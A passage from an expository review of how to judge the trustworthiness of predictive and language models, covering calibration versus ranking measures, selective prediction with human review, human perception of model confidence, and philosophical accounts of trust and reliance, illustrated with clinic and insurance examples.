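The reliance condition hardly restricts the choice of model, because on any finite set of cases some threshold gives the highest utility, even for a model that returns 0.02 for every patient. It does limit the theory to tasks in which the best rule is a threshold. A model can meet the condition and still be unreliable in the senses of truth ratio, repeatability and failure-free operation.

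Competence depends on which inputs count. The two-input model is not competent in the simulation because a better model could use X3. But if nobody had recorded X3, the two-input model would rank cases as well as the recorded data allow, so it would be U-trustworthy. Anyone who claims that a model is competent in this sense should therefore list the inputs.

The standard is also all or nothing. A model that falls slightly short of the best possible utility fails, just as a random guesser does. In their experiments, Vashistha and Farahi relax this by calling the model with the higher utility more trustworthy. That is a sensible way to choose between two models, but it cannot show that either is the best possible.

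The confidence condition has the most serious problem. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true probabilities, or therefore what utility or AUC the best possible model would achieve. Vashistha and Farahi concede that this makes the hypothesis test difficult. Their proposed test would also assume that the model matches the optimum unless the data showed a shortfall, which data from a small test set rarely would. In the test with 299 trials, by contrast, a system counted as reliable only if the data showed that it was.

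Their theorem about AUC also has a gap. It identifies the models that reach the highest possible AUC, but real models fall short of that maximum. Between two such models, the one with the higher AUC may be worse for a particular user. Suppose two models each give the same 1,000 patients either a high or a low score, and 100 of the patients are ill.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a high score | 90 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
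| Healthy patients with a high score | 270 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Total cost if a missed case counts as 9 | 360 | 423 |
| Total cost if a missed case counts as 3 | 300 | 153 |

Model C is better for the clinic. A clinic that has few appointments and counts a missed case as 3 should choose Model D, although its AUC is lower.

### Users who read the score as a probability

A user who thinks both kinds of error are equally bad might treat the shifted model's scores as true risks and act at 0.5, where the true risk is only 0.27. If the clinic used the shifted model with its usual threshold of 0.10, it would refer patients with a true risk as low as 4%, and many of the colonoscopies would be unnecessary. The right threshold would be 0.23.

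To find this threshold, the clinic would have to learn from past outcomes that about 10% of patients who score 0.23 are ill, which amounts to recalibrating the model at one point on its scale. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choosing the best threshold for a miscalibrated model is equivalent to recalibrating it. So under the theory, even when a model ranks patients properly, the user must still match its scores to outcomes. This is fairly little work for one clinic with one set of costs. If many clinics with different costs share the model, each needs its own threshold, and correcting the whole scale once would be simpler.

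Flores and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that users treat the score as a probability and set the threshold according to their costs. They recommend different measures depending on whether each decision is independent and whether the threshold is known when someone chooses the model. The main ones are:

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold uncertain or varied | Brier score, log loss | AUC |
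| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit | Share of places that go to positive cases |

*Net benefit* is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by how bad it is. At a threshold t, that weight is t ÷ (1 − t). At the clinic's threshold of 0.10, the weight is one ninth, so 90 cases found and 115 false positives give a net benefit of 90 − 115 ÷ 9, or about 77 per 1,000 patients. Finding 77 ill patients with no needless colonoscopies would give the same net benefit.

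*Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. Like the Brier score, it rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it gives more weight to extreme trade-offs, in which one kind of error is far worse than the other. It may therefore suit decisions that involve such trade-offs. If a model assigns a 1% probability of disease to a patient who is ill, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty is barely higher, at 0.998, but the log loss rises to 6.9.

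Flores and colleagues agree that ranking is what matters when there is a fixed number of places, such as beds in intensive care. If the clinic has 80 appointments and fills them with the 80 highest scores, the shifted model picks the same patients as ranking them by true risk would, so its probabilities don't need correcting. But this only works if at least 80 patients have a risk above 10%, the threshold for needing a colonoscopy. If only 50 do, the clinic should leave 30 appointments empty, and it needs accurate probabilities to know where to stop.

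Flores and colleagues also give an example in which a model with a lower AUC is the better choice. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, but guidelines disagree on whether this should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They adjusted one model during training to concentrate on the 2% threshold. It had an AUC of 0.591, compared with 0.601 and 0.606 for two logistic regressions, and a much worse Brier score (0.0415 compared with 0.0263, where lower is better). But on a version of the Brier score limited to thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it scored about 18% lower than the regressions. The ordinary Brier score was as misleading here as AUC, because both include thresholds outside that range. The example uses a single data set, and the comparison gives no margin of error.

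The Brier score can also mislead someone who can correct the scores, as it did with the two forecasters and in the simulation. Flores and colleagues deal with this by splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination, much as Murphy did.

### Hand's objection to AUC

People sometimes treat AUC as a summary of how good a model's decisions are across all thresholds. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that this has a serious flaw, beyond the known problem that one model may be better at some thresholds and worse at others. As Flores and colleagues explain the objection, the AUC of a calibrated model is linked to its average cost of errors:

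AUC = 1 − average cost ÷ (2π(1 − π))

Here π is the share of cases that are positive. The loss at a threshold t counts a false positive as t and a false negative as 1 − t. This loss is averaged over the model's own scores, with each score serving as a threshold, so common scores get more weight. The model's scores therefore determine how much each kind of error matters, although this should depend on the people affected.

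The two forecasters' AUCs weight errors differently, even though both forecasters assess the same patients for the same clinic. Forecaster A gives all 100 patients a score of 0.2, so its AUC measures decisions only at that threshold, where a missed case is four times as bad as a false positive. After relabelling, Forecaster B gives 75 patients 0.067 and 25 patients 0.6. Three quarters of the weight in its AUC therefore falls on a threshold of 0.067, where a missed case is 14 times as bad as a false positive. The other quarter falls on 0.6, where a false positive is worse than a missed case.

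Hand proposed an alternative, the H-measure, which applies the same spread of possible costs to every model. According to Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), it reflects the context without requiring the user to fix an exact cost ratio, and it is widely adopted. Flores and colleagues object that users can't easily choose or justify this spread, and prefer to ask them only for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.

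The objection weakens the advice to choose between imperfect models by AUC. It doesn't affect the proof that a properly ranked model is competent, because such a model is the best at every threshold. AUC still measures ranking without reference to costs, but a user who wants to make good decisions needs some link between the ranking and the costs of errors.

### Estimates about groups

Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, apply the same three conditions to a task for which they consider calibration essential. The task is to estimate a property of a group without knowing for certain who belongs to it. For example, an analyst may want the average age of homeowners but have a list of people and their ages that doesn't show who owns a home. She can use a model to estimate each person's probability of owning a home, then average the ages, weighting each by that probability.

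For this task, reliance means that the model is calibrated. Competence means that it is *locally calibrated*:

P(Y = 1 | x, score = a) = a

This is the calibration formula with x added, where x stands for the characteristics that matter to the estimate, such as age or race. The formula has to hold for every combination of these characteristics. They need not be inputs to the model, so an auditor can check calibration by race even if the model is not given a person's race.

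Suppose a model gives 200 people the same score of 0.6 for owning their homes. Half are 30 years old, and 40 of those 100 people are owners. The other half are 70 years old, and 80 of those 100 are owners. In total, 120 of the 200 people, or 60%, own their homes, so the model is calibrated. But because everyone has the same score, the analyst would estimate the owners' average age as 50, when it is actually about 57.

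Vashistha and Farahi found this kind of error in the housing survey. One model beat another on accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error, but only the second gave an unbiased estimate of the average age of homeowners. When they estimated the gap in home ownership between Black and other households, a random forest did better than logistic regression on the same three measures, but both models gave biased estimates.

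Confidence again means a hypothesis test, which is practical here because it needs only scores, outcomes and characteristics. The tester subtracts each person's score from their outcome, which is 1 for an owner and 0 for anyone else. She then multiplies the errors of each pair of people and averages the products, giving more weight to pairs with similar scores and characteristics. If the model is locally calibrated, this average should be close to zero. In the example, the errors average −0.2 for the 30-year-olds and +0.2 for the 70-year-olds, so the product averages about 0.04 for pairs of the same age, which reveals the bias. Averaging over all pairs regardless of age would give about zero.

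In tests on criminal justice data, four standard recalibration methods reduced the errors of a model that predicted reoffending, but the model was still not locally calibrated for age, gender and race. On the housing data, models also failed the test after recalibration with methods designed to make them accurate for many groups at once.

The test assumes that a model is locally calibrated unless there is enough evidence against it. Vashistha and Farahi defend this by arguing that the evaluator bears the burden of proof and needs solid evidence to call a model biased. A model can therefore pass because there is too little data. Every model they tested on 48,660 households and on 32,561 census records failed, while those they tested on 918 heart patients passed. The heart models may have been better calibrated, or the sample may have been too small to detect their miscalibration. The test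 also becomes less likely to detect a problem as the number of characteristics rises.

Local calibration can matter for decisions too. In the earlier example, patients on steroids who scored 0.02 had a true risk of 20%, so the clinic should refer them. It could set a separate threshold for them, but only if it knew that steroids made their scores misleading.

### Which tasks need calibrated probabilities

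The two sides mainly disagree about how people use a model's score. Vashistha and Farahi assume the user can find the best threshold for each model, whereas Flores and colleagues assume the user treats the score as a probability. Their results are compatible once the task is specified.

| Task | What the scores need | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a fixed number of places | The right order | AUC, or the share of places that go to positive cases |
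| Deciding each case with known costs and enough past outcomes to set a threshold | Good separation of cases near the threshold | Net benefit at that threshold |
| Deciding each case when users have different costs and trust the stated probability | Calibration and discrimination | Brier score or log loss over the plausible thresholds |
| Estimating facts about a group | Calibration within every relevant subgroup | A test of local calibration |

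The shifted model would do well at filling places and could be adapted for decisions with known costs. It would do badly if users trusted its numbers. It would also give poor estimates, since its average score is about 68% but only half of the simulated cases are positive.

The mathematical results on both sides are stronger than the experiments. The proof that ranking is enough holds for every properly ranked model, but on the housing data the model chosen by AUC was better by only about the margin of error. The link between the Brier score and the harm from errors is equally general, but the breast cancer example is a single case. Neither paper studied how people set thresholds in practice. The best measure for the clinic depends on whether its staff will check the threshold against outcomes or just enter 0.10 because a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

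## Deciding when to act on an output, check it or withhold it

The clinic's system either books a colonoscopy or sends the patient home. Many systems can also withhold the output and either pass the case to a person or give no answer. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. The system acts on an output only if the model's confidence in it is high enough, so the system's performance depends on the quality of the confidence score as well as the model's accuracy.

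### Chow's rule

Selective prediction began with machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques. Under what engineers now call Chow's rule (Chow, 1957), the machine returns the most probable character if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the case. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower error rate for the same share of rejections. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) adds that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold.

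For example, suppose the insurer's model decides 100 claims. Its confidence is 95% for 50 of them, 80% for 30 and 60% for 20, and these figures are correct.

| Claims the model decides | Claims left for staff | Expected errors by the model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5% |
| The 80 with confidence of 80% or more | 20 | 8.5 | 10.6% |
| The 50 with confidence of 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 5.0% |

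The insurer could work out this table before learning which decisions were right. The best row depends on the cost of errors and checks. If a wrong decision costs £400 and a staff check costs £100, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 25%. The insurer should then check only the 20 least certain claims, for a total expected cost of £5,400, compared with £6,600 for checking none and £6,000 for checking 50.

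When one kind of error is worse than the other, the range of probabilities worth checking is no longer centred on 50%. Suppose the clinic could settle any doubtful case with a stool test that does 0.3 times as much harm as a needless colonoscopy. The test is the best choice when sending the patient home and referring them each have an expected harm above 0.3, which is the case for patients with a risk between about 3% and 70%.

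*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's guarantee fails if the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on satellite and aerial images. If the insurer's model were overconfident only when it rejected claims, the insurer could require higher confidence for rejections than for payments.

### Why the order of the outputs matters most

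If the insurer always sends the 20 least confident outputs to its staff, halving every confidence figure wouldn't change which claims they receive. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that this holds for any recalibration that keeps the outputs in order. Such recalibration can bring the figures closer to how often the outputs are correct, as relabelling did for Forecaster B, but it can't move errors to the bottom of the list. Selection therefore depends mainly on discrimination. Calibration still matters if the insurer wants to set a threshold from its costs or predict its error rate.

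Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its correct outputs before any wrong ones. If a is the model's accuracy on all cases and c is the share of cases it acts on, the ideal accuracy on those cases is:

- 1, if c is no greater than a
- a ÷ c, if c is greater than a.

A model with 80% accuracy could act on 80% of cases without an error if it withheld exactly the outputs that were wrong. If it acted on 90% of cases, its accuracy on them would be at most 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or about 89%. The *selective classification gap* is the difference between this maximum and the system's real accuracy on the cases it acts on.

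Part of the gap comes from poor ranking, which a better confidence score could improve. The rest comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which no score can remove, and from a model too simple for the task, too little data, imperfect training and distribution shift. A large gap therefore does not by itself show that the confidence score is bad.

Rabanser and Papernot compared ways of improving the confidence scores of three neural networks on photographs from 100 categories. Temperature scaling, the division by a constant that Guo and colleagues used, improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. With more than two categories, it can reorder outputs slightly, so it sometimes reduces the gap a little. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the outputs by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot's main experiments used images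 and artificial data, so these effects may differ in size for language models.

They also describe a check that a buyer could use, which involves training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model's predictions identify errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. If they don't, the ranking may be about as good as the available inputs allow.

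For language models, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) suggests that weak discrimination between right and wrong answers is the main reason why standard methods for reducing false answers work less well in practice than expected. Across the studies it reviews, the AUC for this discrimination is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding more than half of its correct answers.

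The share of right answers a model must withhold depends heavily on its AUC. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. To cut the error rate among the answers it gives from 25% to 5%, a model with an AUC of 0.85 could keep about 54% of its right answers. At 0.80 it could keep about a third, and at 0.70 only about 4%.

### A reviewer with time for 20 checks

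Selecting which outputs to check or withhold can make a less accurate model the better choice. Suppose two models each decide 100 claims, and a reviewer who never makes a mistake has time to check 20 of them. She checks the outputs with the lowest confidence and corrects any errors.

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 20 of each model's 100 outputs and corrects every error she finds. Model A makes 10 errors, and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so the 20 outputs she checks contain 2 errors on average and about 8 remain. Model B makes 15 errors, but 12 of them are among its 20 least confident outputs. She checks those 20 and corrects the 12 errors, so 3 remain.

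| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 90% | 85% |
| Errors among the 20 checked outputs | About 2 | 12 |
| Errors left after review | About 8 | 3 |
| Accuracy after review | About 92% | 97% |

A buyer who compared only the models' accuracy would choose Model A and end up with more than twice as many errors. But Model B's advantage depends on how many outputs the reviewer can check. If its 12 low-confidence errors are spread evenly over those 20 outputs, each check removes 0.6 errors on average, compared with 0.1 for Model A. After 10 checks, both models have 9 errors left. If the reviewer has time for fewer than 10, the insurer should choose Model A.

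The example also assumes that Model B's confidence is unusually informative. If its confidence has two levels, low for those 20 outputs and high for the other 80, its AUC is 0.85, which is at the top of the range for language models on factual questions.

### What people make of a model's confidence

The reviewer in the example follows the confidence score exactly and corrects every error she sees. Real users judge for themselves whether an output is right, and their confidence in it may differ from the model's score. Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence* treats trust in a product as something a person either has or lacks, and confidence as a matter of degree. The aim is therefore to match a doctor's confidence to each case, and raising it in every case could do harm.

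Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, point out that people often trust AI advice more when it comes with high confidence, even if the advice is inaccurate. If Model A showed high confidence in a wrong decision, the reviewer could be less likely to notice the error. Lee and colleagues argue that designers should measure a system's *metacognitive sensitivity*, psychologists' name for discrimination. They base their argument on earlier research and don't report a new experiment.

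#### What users can tell from an explanation

Language models usually give their answers in prose, without a confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from that prose. They asked 301 people in the United States to each judge 40 answers and give the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers from the small version of GPT-4o.

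The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from token probabilities but did not show it to participants. They compared this confidence, and participants' confidence in the models' answers, with whether the answers were correct. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. Their confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

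There was also a *discrimination gap*. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, while people did only a little better than chance.

| AUC for separating right from wrong answers | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone used to better answers would reasonably have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because a person who guesses too high on every answer can still give higher figures to the correct answers.

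In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths, worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

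Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed. This suggests that matching wording to confidence would be an easy improvement, although nobody in the study used a system that did so. The models are also old, and the results may not apply to long answers to open questions.

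#### Telling users how accurate the system is

Another approach is to tell users how accurate the system is overall. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people attribute too much confidence to AI systems and can mistake a fast decision for a confident one. One of its experiments suggests that stating the system's overall accuracy prevents people from overestimating its confidence.

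In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) likewise argue that users should see scores for the whole system, such as the F1-score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases the system flags. They cite experiments in which such scores helped people match their reliance to the system's performance.

A single reliability figure for the whole system can correct a user's average confidence in its outputs. But because the figure is the same for every output, it can't help a reviewer with time for 20 checks choose which 20 outputs to check.

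Designers also cannot assume that users will notice their own mistakes. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people made judgements with guidance from a human or an AI system and rated their confidence. The study measured how well these ratings separated right from wrong judgements, with zero meaning not at all. The averages were 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance, so people had only slight insight into when they were wrong.

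### Calibrated scores that mislead a sensible user

A user who reads a calibrated score correctly may still be unable to make the best decisions with it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved this for users who combine a model's confidence with their own. They assume that a rational user always treats higher confidence, from either source, as a reason to act.

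In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a clinic's nurse notes whether each patient worries her before she sees the model's score for that patient. The model gives 200 patients a score of 0.05 and 100 a score of 0.20.

| | Score of 0.05 | Score of 0.20 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse not worried | 2 of 180 ill (1%) | 18 of 50 ill (36%) | 20 of 230 ill (9%) |
| Nurse worried | 8 of 20 ill (40%) | 2 of 50 ill (4%) | 10 of 70 ill (14%) |
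| All patients | 10 of 200 ill (5%) | 20 of 100 ill (20%) | 30 of 300 ill (10%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the nurse's worry is also informative, since the patients who worry her are ill more often. But combining the two causes problems. Some of the patients who worry her take steroids, so their scores are too low. Others have a stomach infection, which causes alarming symptoms and raises the marker in people who don't have the disease.

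If a missed case is as bad as nine needless colonoscopies, the clinic should refer anyone with a risk above 10%. Among the patients who worry the nurse, it should therefore refer those with the low score and send home those with the high score. A nurse who treats a higher score as a stronger reason to refer will never do this. The best she can do is refer everyone except the low-score patients who don't worry her. The errors then add up to 110, compared with 80 under the best policy.

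"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. If the nurse had this table, following it would be rational, even though it means referring at the lower score. But she sees patients one at a time and may never discover the pattern, so the theorem is best read as a warning about what users are likely to learn from calibrated scores.

#### The alignment condition

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that a model's confidence should also be *human-aligned*. Let h be the user's confidence that a patient is ill and b the model's. Perfect alignment requires:

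P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If the user's confidence and the model's confidence are both at least as high in one case as in another, the true risk must be at least as high too. The clinic breaks this condition because, among patients who worry the nurse, the risk drops from 40% to 4% as the model's score rises. When the condition holds, some policy that fits the paper's idea of a rational user is the best possible, and when it almost holds, such a policy comes close to the best.

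One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The clinic would replace the scores of 0.05 and 0.20 with 0.40 and 0.04 for patients who worry the nurse, and with 0.01 and 0.36 for the others. The nurse could then apply the usual threshold of 0.10 and make the best decision in every group. This is close to local calibration, with the user's confidence as the relevant characteristic. But the clinic would have to record how worried she is before showing her the score, and collect enough outcomes at each level of worry.

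#### Evidence that alignment helps

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who gave their confidence before and after seeing the confidence of a model. The four tasks were dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing whether someone had a high income. People did better with the model than alone on all four, but they outperformed the model only at recognising cities, where their confidence and the model's were best aligned.

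This is weak evidence that alignment made the difference, because it comes from four different tasks. The results also don't follow a steady pattern. Alignment was much worse for income than for paintings, but people who saw the model's confidence almost equalled the model on income (AUC of 0.799 compared with 0.800) and fell well short of it on paintings (0.820 compared with 0.867).

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this with an experiment on 703 people. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw an AI system's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess. This confidence was perfectly calibrated by design.

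To reduce alignment in one group, the game showed players a misleading selection of cards. If a pile had more red cards than the AI confidence implied, players tended to see too many black ones, and if it had fewer, they tended to see too many red ones. In two other groups with better alignment, players who started with the wrong guess were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best one.

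That comparison has a weakness, because the groups also saw different selections of cards. A fourth group gives a cleaner test, because its players saw cards chosen in the same misleading way but with AI confidence that the researchers had adjusted using multicalibration. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one, and weak for the rest. The researchers expect more data and finer adjustment to produce a larger effect.

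### When confidence doesn't help

A confidence score improves decisions only if a person or system responds to it. Suppose the insurer's system pays or rejects every claim automatically. Model B then makes 15 errors and Model A makes 10, so Model B's better confidence score doesn't help. If the system can withhold 20 outputs, Model B is better again, making 3 errors in the 80 claims it decides while Model A makes about 8, but the customers who made the other 20 claims would still be waiting for an answer.

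Review can also add errors if the reviewer is less accurate than the model on the cases she checks. Suppose she is right on 80% of the claims she reviews, whether or not the model was right, and her judgement replaces the model's. With Model A, she corrects 1.6 of the 2 errors on average but spoils 3.6 of the 18 correct outputs, so the total rises from 10 errors to 12. With Model B, she corrects 9.6 of the 12 errors and spoils 1.6 of the 8 correct outputs, so the total falls from 15 to 7. She is less accurate overall than either model, but she is much more accurate than Model B on the claims she reviews for it, where Model B is right only 40% of the time.

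In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers but did not help them answer more questions correctly, because their own answers were no better than the model's.

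Reviewers are more useful when they have information that the model lacks. Dorsch and Deroy discuss the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child mistreatment. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory, and otherwise staff decide whether to investigate. Staff can consider facts that the tool has no data on, such as a custody dispute in which the parents keep reporting each other.

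Selection also fails when the errors come with high confidence. After the reviewer has checked Model B's 20 least confident outputs, the 3 remaining errors are among 80 outputs that all look safe. Checking 20 more would find fewer than one error on average. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the selective classification gap grew as the test data moved further from the training data, because the networks became confidently wrong more often. Withholding doubtful outputs therefore protects users least when conditions have changed, even though they may need the protection most then.

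Any system that checks only doubtful cases would leave the man on steroids unchecked, because his score of 0.02 is below the 3% at which the clinic would order a stool test.

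## Whether a model can be trustworthy in one respect and not another

The model that sent the man on steroids home was repeatable and may have been well calibrated, but it could not assess patients like him competently. Calling the whole model trustworthy or untrustworthy would hide these differences.

### Eight combinations

In this section, a model is reliable if its results are repeatable, and competent if it can do its intended task well enough for its users. The test for confidence is whether the model's stated confidence is calibrated. All three are matters of degree, so "yes" in the table means good enough for the job.

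| Repeatable | Competent | Calibrated | Example | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Forecaster B after relabelling | Deciding cases, with a threshold based on the costs of errors |
| Yes | Yes | No | The shifted model | Ranking cases, or deciding them with a threshold based on past outcomes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Forecaster A | Estimating how many patients are ill, but not which ones |
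| Yes | No | No | Robodebt | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | An agent that solves 80% of tasks, fails on different ones each time and states 80% | Tasks it can try again, with its confidence showing how many attempts to plan |
| No | Yes | No | The same agent, if it always states 99% | Tasks where a separate test can check each result |
| No | No | Yes | The random guesser in ConfidenceBench, who always states 25% | None, except as a signal to ask someone else |
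| No | No | No | DeepSeek-V3 on Adam Kalai's birthday | None |

Two of the examples involve no stated percentage. Robodebt treated its averaged incomes as facts, which amounts to claiming certainty. DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to answer only if it knew the date, so giving a date implied confidence.

Calibration makes an agent that solves 80% of tasks more useful. If users know the true success rate and can recognise a success, they can plan for several attempts. Two independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success, and three give more than 99%. Users who believed a stated success rate of 99% would plan for only one attempt, which would fail one time in five.

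The same model can belong in different rows for different tasks. An insurer could have budgeted with the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, but the model was not competent to find the patients who most needed care. The row can also differ between groups of patients. The clinic's model may have all three qualities for most patients but only repeatability for those on steroids.

A buyer can check repeatability without knowing any right answers, by running some cases twice. Checking competence and calibration requires outcomes, which may take months to arrive. A system like Robodebt therefore passes the easiest test and fails the ones that people are more likely to put off.

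### Where the qualities overlap

If each question has one correct answer, a model that is always right must also be repeatable. It may still be badly calibrated, for example if it assigns 60% confidence to every answer when 100% would be accurate.

Competence limits how much results can vary even when a model is imperfect. If its chance of being right on each case is p, the chance that two runs are both right or both wrong is:

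p² + (1 − p)²

If a model makes a two-way decision correctly with probability p, two independent runs on the same case will agree 68% of the time when p is 80%, about 90% when p is 95%, and 98% when p is 99%. If some cases are harder than others, the runs will agree more often for the same average success rate. A highly competent model therefore can't be very unrepeatable, and the rows for competent but unrepeatable models describe fewer systems as models improve. Robodebt shows that a perfectly repeatable system can still be incompetent.

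A calibrated model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy, so a model that is right 60% of the time can't be calibrated if its stated confidence averages 90%.

A calibrated model that also discriminates perfectly is always right. Suppose every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one. Then no ill patient has the same score as a healthy one, so the patients at each score are either all ill or all healthy. A calibrated score equals the share of patients with that score who are ill, so it must be 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one.

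This doesn't carry over fully to the confidence a language model states in its own answers. A model could answer 40% of questions correctly, stating 100% confidence in those answers and 0% in the rest. Its calibration and discrimination would be perfect, even though 60% of its answers would be wrong. Its users would never be misled, but they would have to get those answers elsewhere.

Some of the overlap comes from definitions. Sosa's account of ability and that of Harding and Sharadin both require reliable success, so a competent model has a good truth ratio in suitable conditions. Dorsch and Deroy instead define reliability as consistent competence, both in the cases a system handles and in relevant situations that never arise. They mention staff who found the Allegheny child welfare tool unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it again. Repeatability is necessary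 for reliability in this sense, but not sufficient. Robodebt would not count as reliable, because it was consistently incompetent at judging irregular incomes.

### Whether one quality can make up for another

One view is that people should rely on a model only as far as its weakest quality allows. Repeatability and calibration did not help the man on steroids. A hospital that took this view would set a minimum for each quality and reject any model that fell below one of them. It would have to choose these minimums separately for each task, because there is no common scale for comparing, for example, an AUC of 0.81 with a calibration error of 0.05.

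The opposing view is that a model's trustworthiness depends on whether someone can act on its confidence. In the reviewer example, the less accurate Model B was the better choice only because someone could check its doubtful outputs. A hospital with a strict minimum for accuracy might reject Model B even if the hospital had a reviewer who would make that model the safer choice.

Past outcomes can be used to correct poor calibration, as they were for Forecaster B, and running a model several times can make up for poor repeatability. Suppose that on each run a model has an independent 80% chance of correctly paying or rejecting a claim. If the insurer runs it five times and takes the majority decision, that decision will be right 94% of the time. But if the model always gets the same fifth of claims wrong, the majority will be wrong on those claims too, so here it is better for the errors to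 vary.

A lack of competence is the hardest to make up for. When a model gives a calibrated statement of low confidence, the case can go to somebody else, but that person must be able to decide it. This only helps if confidence is low in the cases the model is likely to get wrong, and it was not low for the man on steroids.

Minimum standards therefore make most sense for a system that acts alone. If people review its outputs, they can accept some weaknesses, as long as the review can catch the resulting errors. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two approaches when they score agents. Good consistency can offset poor predictability in their overall score, but nothing can offset a poor safety score, which they keep separate.

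### Trust and reliance

Philosophers disagree about whether any combination of these qualities would make a model trustworthy. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) attributes the lack of an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI" to differences in worldview.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates the difference with Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her, but she wasn't trustworthy.

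Many philosophers think trusting someone means relying on them and something more. In their broad sense, relying on a person or object means acting on the assumption that it will do what is needed, as passengers rely on seat belts. In 1986 Annette Baier argued that trust also involves assuming the other person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley focused on commitments. Durán and Pozzi explain that a patient can feel betrayed if her doctor breaks a commitment to her, but a driver can't reasonably demand an apology from a car that won't start.

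Hawley also held that distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it involves moral criticism. Most people neither trust nor distrust their doctor to repair a car, since the doctor has made no commitment to do so. If this applies to software, the word "untrustworthy" doesn't fit the clinic's model either.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. He identifies five elements of trusting someone to do something:

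- confidence that they will do it
- a belief that they are competent to do it
- vulnerability if they don't
- the possibility of feeling betrayed
- a belief that they have a suitable motive, such as goodwill or a sense of obligation.

Ryan accepts that confidence, competence and vulnerability can apply to AI. But he thinks a system without feelings or moral responsibility can't have the right motive or betray anyone. When a lift is out of order, people may be disappointed, but the lift hasn't betrayed them. He also discusses an employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him, but his good record doesn't make him trustworthy.

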